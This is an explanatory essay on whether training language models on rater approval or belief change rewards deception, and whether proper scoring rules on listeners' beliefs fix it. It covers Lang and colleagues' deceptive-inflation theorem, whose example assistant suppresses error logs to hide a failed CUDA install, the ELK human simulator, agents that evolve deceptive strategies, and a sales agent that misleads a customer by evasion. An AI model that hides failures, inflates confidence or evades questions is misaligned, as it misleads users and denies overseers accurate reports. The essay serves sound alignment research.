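# How optimizing for listeners' beliefs builds toward deceptive capability in AI training

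## Approval, belief change and accuracy as training rewards

Developers first train a large language model, a program that produces text, to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. They then train it on feedback, much of which has come from people who read its answers and rate how good they seem. These people can only judge an answer as it appears to them, so their ratings depend on what the answer leads them to believe. Some researchers worry that rewarding a model for producing those beliefs pushes it toward deception. Others think beliefs are fine to reward, provided the training compares them with the truth.

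### How a model learns from ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the first model answers a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later RLHF, and another 31,000 in the last step.

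Most reward models rest on a simple formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. If raters pick the more assertive of two answers three times out of four, that answer's score ends up about 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and the next stage of training pushes the model toward answers like it. Whether the answer was true affects its score only as far as it affected the raters' choices.

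*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused: whether an answer is correct, how a human rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Human raters work under time limits, overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns from their ratings and inherits those weaknesses. Developers know that its score is a proxy and commonly add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, which limits how far training can exploit the proxy's mistakes.

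RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Lambert describes preference training as mostly shaping style and the qualities of an answer that are hard to specify. Many requests fall under preference training, including questions whose answers no program can check and the reader can't easily check either.

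### The speaker's credence and the listener's

Here, the speaker is the model that makes a statement, and the listener is the person or model that reads it. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a speaker or listener gives to a claim. The speaker has a credence before writing, and the listener has one after reading.

A model's "credence" is partly a convention of measurement. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recorded this figure for several hundred questions. They then showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In an invented example from the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while a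 reader who sees only a fluent explanation gives it 0.95. The experiments found a gap in the same direction. GPT-3.5's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time. For readers of its explanations the figure was 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in these experiments are old by now, but the measurements show that a model's credence and its readers' credence can differ even when nobody trains for it.

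The confidence a speaker puts into words is a third quantity, between these two. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer seemed to express. The ranges were wide, running on average from 0.39 to 0.61 in English. They also differed by language, with Japanese readers giving strong expressions of certainty lower numbers than readers of most of the other languages did. So a speaker who picks a hedge still can't know exactly how confident it will leave a given listener.

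A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel, and found that models trained to follow instructions had larger gaps between the two and worse calibration. Terranova and colleagues agree that models lose calibration when they put their uncertainty into words, but in their tests instruction training improved the calibration of stated confidence and worsened that of internal confidence. The effect of instruction training may well depend on the task and the prompt.

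A speaker is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 60% of the answers it gives with a credence of 0.6 should be correct. The same test works for listeners, so 60% of the claims they come away believing at 0.6 should be true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) defines the calibration of a model's text by the forecasts a reader makes after reading it. Under this definition, a text full of careful percentages is badly calibrated if readers misread them. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts claims into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's confidence and the share of its claims that proved true.

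Listeners' beliefs can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 90% of the time on easy cases and 30% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If the model leaves every patient 60% confident in their diagnosis, the patients are perfectly calibrated but have learned nothing about which diagnoses to trust. A good training target has to reward informative beliefs as well as calibrated ones.

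### Three kinds of reward

Let b be the listener's credence in the claim after reading, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

An approval reward rises when the listener likes, accepts or rates the answer highly. Ratings also depend on things other than belief, such as tone and formatting, but with those held fixed, a listener who is sure the answer is right will usually rate it higher than one who has doubts. So the reward has the form g(b), where g increases with the listener's belief b. In practice g can be crude. Wen and colleagues measured approval by asking evaluators for their confidence in steps of 25% and counting anything above 50% as agreement.

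A belief-shift reward rises as the listener moves toward a belief chosen in advance, whether or not that belief is true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a courtroom game built from historical London trials. One model argues for conviction, and another plays the juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three messages. The prosecuting model's reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small term for correct formatting. The initial probability is fixed before the prosecuting model writes anything, so this reward also has the form g(b), and no term in it depends on whether the accused was guilty.

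An accuracy reward compares the listener's belief with the correct answer, so it has the form S(b, y).

Although g(b) doesn't include y, approval can still depend on the truth through what the listener finds out. A doctor who orders a test after reading a confident wrong diagnosis will end with a low b, and an approval reward collected at that point would penalize the mistake. The less listeners can check, the less approval depends on the truth.

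The choice of formula for S matters a good deal, and the right tool is the proper scoring rule, which comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q, announces probability p, and receives a penalty once the weather is known. The scoring rule is proper if announcing p = q minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. Brier's own rule, the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

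An accuracy reward puts the listener's credence b where the forecaster's announcement used to be. The speaker announces nothing to the scorer; it writes some text, the text leaves the listener at b, and the penalty is (b − y)². If the speaker's credence is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − b)² + (1 − q)b² = q(1 − q) + (b − q)²

The speaker's choice of words does not affect q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the matter is to begin with. The other term is zero when the listener ends up exactly as confident as the speaker, and it grows as the listener's confidence moves further above or below the speaker's. The rule also rewards information, as the earlier easy and hard diagnoses show. The average penalty per case is 0.24 when everyone is left at 0.6, but 0.15 when people are left at 0.9 on the easy cases and 0.3 on the hard ones.

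### One diagnosis and three ways to word it

Band and colleagues use the example of a medical model that is 60% confident in a diagnosis, and the rest of this argument uses a version of it. A model assigns a credence of 0.6 to the claim "the patient has condition A" and can choose among three wordings. The listener's credence starts at 0.5. For simplicity, let the approval reward equal b.

| What the model writes | Listener's credence b | Approval reward | Belief-shift reward | Expected squared error |
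|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It could be condition A, but several other things would look like this." | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.28 |
| "Condition A is the likeliest explanation, at about 60%." | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.24 |
| "The symptoms and the scan both fit condition A," then a paragraph on how the disease produces them. | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.45 | 0.3625 |

Approval and belief shift are both highest for the wording that leaves the listener at 0.95. Squared error is lowest at 0.6, so an accuracy reward favours the wording that conveys the model's own uncertainty. It also penalizes underselling the diagnosis, though less here, because 0.4 is closer to 0.6 than 0.95 is. The most persuasive wording leaves out the 40% chance that the diagnosis is wrong, but it need not contain any false sentences.

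A cruder approval reward, where the listener accepts any diagnosis they believe at more than 0.5, still favours 0.95 over 0.6 when averaged over many listeners. Both levels of belief get the same reward, but real listeners interpret the same statement differently. Some will read "about 60%" as a coin flip and reject the diagnosis, while almost nobody will reject the confident version.

A reward can depend on the truth and still encourage exaggeration. Suppose it is based on the plain distance between b and y instead of the square of that distance. The expected distances are 0.52, 0.48 and 0.41, so the best wording is again the one that leaves the listener at 0.95. Plain distance rewards exaggeration because it is not a proper scoring rule. Improper rules are also used in practice. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and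 $1 for an incorrect one, $4 and $2 for the same outcomes at 75% confidence, and $2 for saying they were unsure. An evaluator who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the resulting confidences as true probabilities.

The table computes expected error from the model's own credence, but in training, the accuracy reward depends on actual outcomes. If diagnoses that the model holds at 0.6 turn out right only half the time, the reward is highest when listeners end at 0.5. The accuracy reward therefore has the advantage of correcting an overconfident speaker as well as a misleading one, but it requires someone to know the right answers. Approval and belief change can be measured without knowing them, which is a large part of why developers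 can use those rewards on questions where an accuracy reward isn't available.

### The positions in dispute

One view is that rewarding a model for its effect on listeners' beliefs leads to deception. When the reward is approval or belief change, the model gets more of it by making listeners more confident than the evidence justifies. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for raters who see only part of what a model did. A stronger version of the view includes accuracy rewards. To reliably leave a listener 60% confident in a claim, a model has to learn which words lead to which beliefs, and it could use the same knowledge to leave them 95% confident. This is a claim about the model's capabilities, and it could be true even if training rewards only honesty.

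The opposing view is that accurate belief in the listener is a sound target. Under a proper scoring rule, exaggeration and false modesty both reduce the speaker's reward. People consult a model to form beliefs they can act on, so on this view training should score those beliefs directly, as Band and colleagues did with a simulated reader.

A reward can also leave out the listener and score the speaker's own stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for a correct answer with a proper score on the probability the model assigns to it. With the Brier score, if the model states its confidence honestly, an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. This isn't always true with the logarithmic score: an answer with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while one that is certainly wrong, and is given a probability of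 0, earns 0. In the diagnosis case, this kind of reward would teach the model to state 60% and would give it no reason to learn how readers respond. But it also would not penalize a long, confident explanation accompanying the 60% that left the patient 95% sure.

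## The case that rewarding belief rewards deception

The argument against approval and belief-shift rewards has three premises.

1. The reward depends on what the listener believes after reading, whether or not the belief is true.
2. In some cases a false or overconfident belief earns more than an accurate one, and the model can produce it.
3. Training finds those cases and makes the outputs behind them more common.

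If all three premises hold, training makes the model mislead its listeners more often. *Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should align AI systems to, argues for a strong version of this conclusion. It says that the pressure to look good to evaluators comes from the training target itself, and that developers have made what progress they have on honesty by working against the preference signal. But each premise fails under some conditions.

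### When the premises hold

The first premise holds only if listeners can't check the answer before rating it, and it fails if a program does the checking. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models AI systems that design their own successors, makes a similar point about selection in general. Criteria that don't rely on human judgment could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though they would not end reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly).

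Training can still reward misleading people when some listeners check the answers. Suppose half the patients learn the right answer before they rate the diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of 0.6. These patients approve only correct diagnoses, so their ratings average 0.6 for any wording. The other half give 0.6 to the honest wording and 0.95 to the confident one. Overall, the honest wording averages 0.6 and the confident one 0.775. Checking halves the confident wording's advantage but doesn't reverse it. To reverse it, enough listeners would have to catch mistakes and rate a confident mistake worse than a hedged one.

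The second premise depends on how much the model knows. If approval equals the listener's credence, leaving the patient with a credence of 0.95 earns 0.35 more than honesty when the model's own credence is 0.6, but only 0.05 more when it is 0.9. A model that knows the answer and can show why has little to gain from exaggerating. The gain is largest when the model is unsure or wrong and the listener can't tell. More capable models might therefore be under less pressure to mislead on questions they have mastered, although people also ask them harder questions, whose answers are harder to check. The model also needs the skill to create the false belief, because an explanation with an obvious hole in it earns no approval.

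As for the third premise, reinforcement learning compares outputs that the model happens to produce. Suppose the model uses the three wordings of the diagnosis equally often. Their approval rewards are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95, which average 0.65. Common training methods make outputs that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the first update already favours the confident wording and suppresses the honest one.

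Training can't reinforce an output that the model never produces. If a deceptive strategy appears once in a million answers, and training draws one answer to each of 31,000 prompts (the number in InstructGPT's last step), the strategy has about a 3% chance of appearing at all. Overconfidence appears often enough to be reinforced, because the text that models first learn from is full of confident explanations of doubtful claims.

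The penalty for straying from the starting model also has an uneven effect. If the penalty has strength β, the best-scoring policy multiplies the starting odds between any two outputs by e^(reward gap/β). If the model starts by choosing the confident wording 20% of the time and the honest one 80%, the reward gap of 0.35 raises the confident wording to about 89% when β = 0.1, but only to 26% when β = 1. A strategy with the same payoff that starts at one in a million stays below one in 10,000 in both cases. The third premise is therefore much better supported for ordinary overstatement than for elaborate schemes, at least while exploration is limited and the penalty stays in place.

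There is some evidence that optimization finds deceptive strategies when they work. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents refined their strategies in competitive settings where only winning counted, and they drifted toward highly deceptive ones. Honest strategies could also win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric and generalized less well to new scenarios. Competition probably favours deception more than ordinary question answering does, because users can stop trusting an assistant that deceives them.

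*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives conditions under which an AI system doesn't outgrow deception as it becomes more useful. Each system in the paper's model has a level of real capability and a deception strategy. The two evolve independently and their contributions add up to the system's fitness, so selection pushes both contributions toward their maximum. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the contributions simply add up. Real usefulness can instead reduce the gain from deception, because once a good, true explanation has raised a listener's belief to 0.95, the listener has almost no approval left to give.

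### Early statements of the worry

Several researchers made versions of this argument in 2021, before chatbots trained on human ratings were widely used. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned that any system with an incentive to convince people may deceive them, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth. They were discussing debate, a training method in which two models argue and a human judge picks the winner. They still thought it was probably better to have debating models than not, because they hoped that what people find convincing would correlate well with what is true. They also cited a negotiation agent that had learned to deceive by playing against itself, although no one had designed it to do so.

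In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) focused on how an AI system selects its statements. A system that sells products might choose whichever coherent statements are likely to lead to a sale. They warned that reinforcement learning on clicks could produce "optimised falsehoods", perhaps without the developers knowing. They still listed one form of human feedback, training on people's judgments of truth, among the ways to make models more truthful.

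They also noticed that a model can spread falsehoods and still pass a test that compares its statements with its own beliefs. If false statements earn reward, the model has an incentive to believe them. In the diagnosis example, training might raise both the speaker's and the patient's credence to 0.95, leaving them in agreement but overconfident.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered cases where people can't see what happened. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Footage of a convincing fake looks just as good as footage of the diamond.

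An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's information. People can train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people. If the people labelling the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

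Christiano and his co-authors considered letting one person operate the vault, try to trick other observers, and then label the footage. The labels would include some tricks that a typical observer would miss. But a reporter could still match those labels by simulating an observer who thinks of more possibilities than any real one, and it could still give wrong answers about tricks beyond human understanding. The problem therefore extends to models that don't persuade anyone, because a training signal made of human beliefs can reward a reporter for agreeing with what people already believe.

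### What Lang and colleagues proved

Lang and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. In their setting, a model carries out a series of actions, such as commands on a computer, and a rater sees only part of what happens. Let s be the full course of events and o(s) the part the rater sees. The rater's belief, B(s′ | o), gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might lie behind what they saw. Let G(s) be how good s really is by the rater's own standards. The rater can't observe s, so they judge it by averaging over what may have happened:

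G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible s′

The rater then chooses between the two runs in each pair according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats G_obs as if it were G.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. J(π) is the average true value of the runs it produces, and J_obs(π) is their average value as it appears to the rater. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Such a policy makes the rater believe that good outcomes are likely, whereas maximizing J would make them likely.

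Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistakes into two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, and averaging over the runs of a policy gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

where the bars mark averages. Theorem 4.5 follows almost directly. Compare a policy π_obs that RLHF favours with a policy π* that is truly best, and suppose that neither is optimal by the other's measure. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the left side of the equation is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, which means that the rater overestimates π_obs more than π*, underestimates it less, or both.

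Lang and colleagues call the combination of more overestimation and a higher J_obs deceptive inflation. They chose the name to fit *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, which defines deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. Overjustification is the combination of less underestimation and a lower true value. The model gives the rater a more accurate picture, but the rater wouldn't have chosen to give up that value for it.

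Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained the two failures to Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) by imagining himself cleaning the house as a child. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that his parents saw him working while they tried to watch television, would be overjustification.

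The theorem assumes a single rater with fixed values who chooses according to expected value, and that the same events always produce the same observations. The rater's beliefs can be sensible or absurd. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are. It also doesn't guarantee deceptive inflation, since overjustification alone would satisfy the theorem. Because it compares optimal policies, weak exploration or a strong penalty can keep an actual model from reaching the policy it describes.

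Emmons explained the choice of π* as the benchmark with the example of a phone book. A policy that does nothing leaves people with less accurate beliefs than one that reads the phone book aloud to them, but few would call doing nothing deceptive. Comparing against π*, the policy that serves the rater best, avoids this problem. Filan pointed out that, oddly, a policy that misleads people less than π* does would then not count as deceptive, even if it caused some false beliefs.

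### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an assistant that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. Working drivers earn 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A failed CUDA attempt hidden this way subtracts 5 + r, where r measures how much the rater dislikes concealment.

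After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with errors suppressed. A successful install looks the same in the log whether or not errors were suppressed. A hidden failure looks the same as stopping, because in both cases the log shows working drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. A rater who sees this log assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and 1 − p_hide to the innocent explanation, that the assistant never tried to install CUDA.

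Stopping is worth 1 in total and a hidden failure 1 − 5 − r, so to the rater a silent log is worth

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + r)

Suppressing errors changes the log only when the installation fails, and an openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding therefore earns more than logging when 1 − p_hide × (5 + r) > −4, which simplifies to

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so even a rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that a silent log means a failure was concealed would still reward concealment on balance. The threshold falls as the rater cares more about concealment, to 0.5 when r = 5 and to 0.2 when r = 20.

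The table shows the three options when CUDA has an even chance of installing, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5.

| After installing the drivers | True value (J) | Value as it looks to the rater (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but RLHF favours hiding errors. Even though the rater suspects a hidden failure half the time, a silent log still looks better to them than an error message.

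More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers. If p_hide is 0.9, the rater will probably take the silent log for a cover-up, so stopping looks worth −4.4. An attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF then favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, just to show the rater that the assistant isn't hiding anything, which is overjustification. If the rater is less suspicious and p_hide drops below 0.83, RLHF goes back to favouring hidden errors. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

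In a second example, the assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a Python package, and the normal log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails. Here a trusting rater creates the problem. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and an unwanted detailed log carries a penalty of 1. RLHF then favours skipping NumPy and letting the rater assume it is installed if the rater's credence that a log with no mention of NumPy means a successful installation is above 0.3, and favours the detailed log if that credence is below 0.3.

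Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices and computed the best policy for each. The behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These environments have only a few states, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how often the problem arises with real models and raters.

### Would a better model of the rater help?

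The gap between J and J_obs disappears if the rater knows the policy, understands the environment and updates their beliefs perfectly. In the CUDA example, suppose the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. A rater who knows this will read every silent log as a hidden failure, worth −5. If the installation has an even chance of success, the rater will estimate the policy's value correctly, at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is less than the 3.5 for normal logging.

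The rater can still be wrong about particular runs in other settings, but their overestimates and underestimates cancel out across the policy as a whole. Such a rater could work out the policy's average value in advance, without a log. Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, and raters must judge a silent log by what they think assistants usually do.

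Another approach is to leave the rater's beliefs as they are and have the training algorithm correct for them. If developers knew B exactly, they could look for true values that would explain the rater's choices. But more than one set of values can explain the same choices. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not errors are suppressed, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely, and both are actually worth 11. The rater would make the same choices if success with suppressed errors were worth 21 and success with normal logging were worth 1. Even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs, an algorithm could infer those values and train the assistant to hide errors.

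This ambiguity doesn't always arise. In the NumPy example, the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, and the unambiguous logs provide enough information to work out the rest. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the rater's beliefs, in four settings drawn from the two examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, since the rater's choices hadn't settled the true values. They also constructed a case where some values consistent with the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

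When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But someone still has to estimate those beliefs, which differ from person to person, and people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced a long log.

Raters can't always solve the problem by changing how they rate, either. Suppose a model can choose A, B or C. The rater likes C best but can't tell it from B, and choosing C occasionally produces outcome A by accident. If the learned reward is higher for the shared appearance of B and C than for A, B earns the most reward because it produces that appearance every time. If the reward is higher for A, A earns the most. So no way of rating what the rater can see makes C earn more on average than both A and B.

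### The objection that models don't pursue reward

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Sam Ringer objects that the common explanation of the worry, that models will deceive raters in order to get more reward, misdescribes reinforcement learning. The model never receives the reward. Only the training program uses it, to decide how to adjust the model's parameters. Ringer compares this to breeding dogs that sit on command, as opposed to training one dog with biscuits. Nothing in the process requires the model to want a high score, or even to have any notion of one.

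The objection is right about the mechanism, but the three premises don't involve motives. They require only that misleading outputs sometimes score higher and that training makes high-scoring outputs more common. In the essay's own restatement, people may approve of behaviour they would reject if they knew more, and training will reinforce it. Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the model. If trial and error leads a model to suppress error messages because doing so gets better ratings, the model meets the definition even if it doesn't understand why the ratings improve.

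The essay distinguishes this from a more worrying possibility, in which training produces a model with its own goal that closely tracks approval, and the model deceives people to achieve that goal. The three premises don't establish this second possibility, which also requires that training on approval produces goal-directed models. That might be true, but a rise in misleading answers wouldn't prove it.

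Dropping the talk of motives also makes the argument less useful for predicting behavior in new situations. The essay describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept heading right, because the reward had reinforced running right as much as reaching the coin.

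A model trained for approval might learn a confident style and use it with everyone, including experts who find it off-putting. Or it might learn to predict what each listener will believe and adapt its explanations accordingly. Both models could earn high approval during training, but the second would have a skill it could use to mislead people in situations its training never covered.

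## The case for rewarding accurate belief in listeners

Approval and belief-shift rewards cause trouble because they don't depend on whether the listener's belief is true. One remedy is to stop scoring listeners' beliefs and score only the confidence the model states, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* does. Another is to keep scoring listeners' beliefs but compare them with the correct answer. The case for the second remedy is that people act on the beliefs they take away from a text, and those beliefs can be wrong even when every number in the text is right.

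### What a stated number leaves out

Scoring a model's stated probabilities can't detect when readers misunderstand its wording. If a model calls a diagnosis with a 60% probability "fairly likely" and the doctor takes this to mean 80%, a reward for the accuracy of the doctor's belief would fall. Training would then move the model toward wordings that doctors read correctly. A fixed dictionary of hedges wouldn't prevent these misreadings, because readers interpret the same hedge very differently.

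Much of what makes a text sound confident is implicit. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) distinguish explicit markers of confidence, such as "I am 100% confident", from implicit ones, such as an authoritative tone or extra detail. The models they tested sometimes added invented memories to their answers, such as having seen a film in the theatre. A reader may take such a memory as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, but it contains no probability to score.

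Speakers can also mislead by being evasive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a support agent selling a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about the touchscreen, the agent praises the "responsive panel", and when the customer asks for something portable, the agent replies that the laptop fits easily into backpacks. The customer ends up believing that the laptop is light, lasts all day and has a touchscreen. A language model that checked each reply for deception flagged none, so the problem was visible only in the customer's beliefs.

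Long answers are harder to score because they have no single probability to compare with a single outcome. A paragraph makes many claims with different degrees of certainty, and it may help with questions that nobody had asked when the model wrote it. Band and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the reader a question along with the text and scoring the reader's answer.

### Why the expected reward peaks at the true probability

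Band and colleagues represent the reader as a function that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. A doctor who has read a clinical note, for example, might give condition A a probability of 0.2 and condition B 0.8. The researchers judge a text's calibration by its reader's forecasts, so a model can be "linguistically calibrated" for one reader and not for another.

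The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer y:

R = log f(x, z)_y

For a yes-or-no claim, let q be the probability that the claim is true, given what the model knows, and let b be the reader's credence. The expected reward is

q log b + (1 − q) log(1 − b)

As b rises, the expected reward changes at a rate of q/b − (1 − q)/(1 − b). The rate is positive when b is below q and negative when b is above q, so the expected reward peaks at b = q. For the diagnosis with q = 0.6, it is −0.75 if the patient's belief ends up at 0.4, −0.67 at 0.6 and −1.23 at 0.95.

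The same is true with more than two possible answers. If answer y has true probability p_y, the expected reward splits into two parts:

Σ p_y log f_y = Σ p_y log p_y − Σ p_y log(p_y / f_y)

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on what the model writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities.

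A trivia question has one right answer, so a perfect forecast would give that answer a probability of 1. A model that doesn't know the answer can't reliably lead its readers to that forecast, so it does best on average by leaving them with a probability that matches how often it is right on questions of that kind. Learning more facts would raise the reward further, so the log score favours knowledge as well as candour.

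Band and colleagues care about calibration because it affects the decisions readers make afterwards. They use a theorem by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues that links each kind of calibration to a class of decisions. Suppose a reader can answer a question or decline, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for declining and 0 for a right answer. A calibrated reader should answer whenever their credence is above 0.7, and can work out their average loss in advance. If a text makes readers 95% confident in diagnoses that are right 60% of the time, they will answer every time and expect an average loss of 0.05. Their actual average loss will be 0.4, which is more than they would have lost by declining.

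### Training against a simulated reader

Band and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its topic.

The first training stage teaches the model to express uncertainty. The researchers sampled eight paragraphs for each request and had a stronger model, Claude 2, merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would give Alt-J a probability of about 90% and Blur about 5%. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

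The second stage is reinforcement learning on the log score. Having people or a large model read every paragraph would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a simulated reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One part lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. The researchers also added the usual penalty for straying too far from the starting model, the first-stage version of Llama.

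This reader had an obvious weakness. It judged each answer separately, so nothing forced its probabilities to add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give every answer a probability of 1 would earn the maximum score, whichever answer was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

R = log f(x, z)_y − λ |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′|, summed over every possible answer y′

The researchers prove that this score is strictly proper when λ is greater than 1. Inflating the probabilities so that they add up to Z, where Z is above 1, can raise the expected log score by at most log Z. This is always less than Z − 1, and the penalty subtracts at least Z − 1. The researchers used λ = 5. On a question with two possible answers at 60% and 40%, the model would lose 5 points if a reader gave both a probability of 1, but only 0.67 points on average for an honest forecast.

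One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim, who also invented the car muffler, invented for guns (the silencer). A version of Llama that the researchers had trained only to be correct wrote confidently about the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated version gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and "the machine gun" 25%. A reader who took these numbers at face value would give the silencer 25%, so the model would score log 0.25, or about −1.4. A reader who was certain of the machine gun would give the silencer 0%. The researchers counted this as 0.0001 to avoid an infinite penalty, so the model would score about −9.2.

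The table shows TriviaQA results for simulated readers and for people. Calibration error here is the expected calibration error of the reader's top answer.

| How Llama 2 7B was trained | Accuracy, simulated readers | Calibration error, simulated readers | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
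| First stage only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

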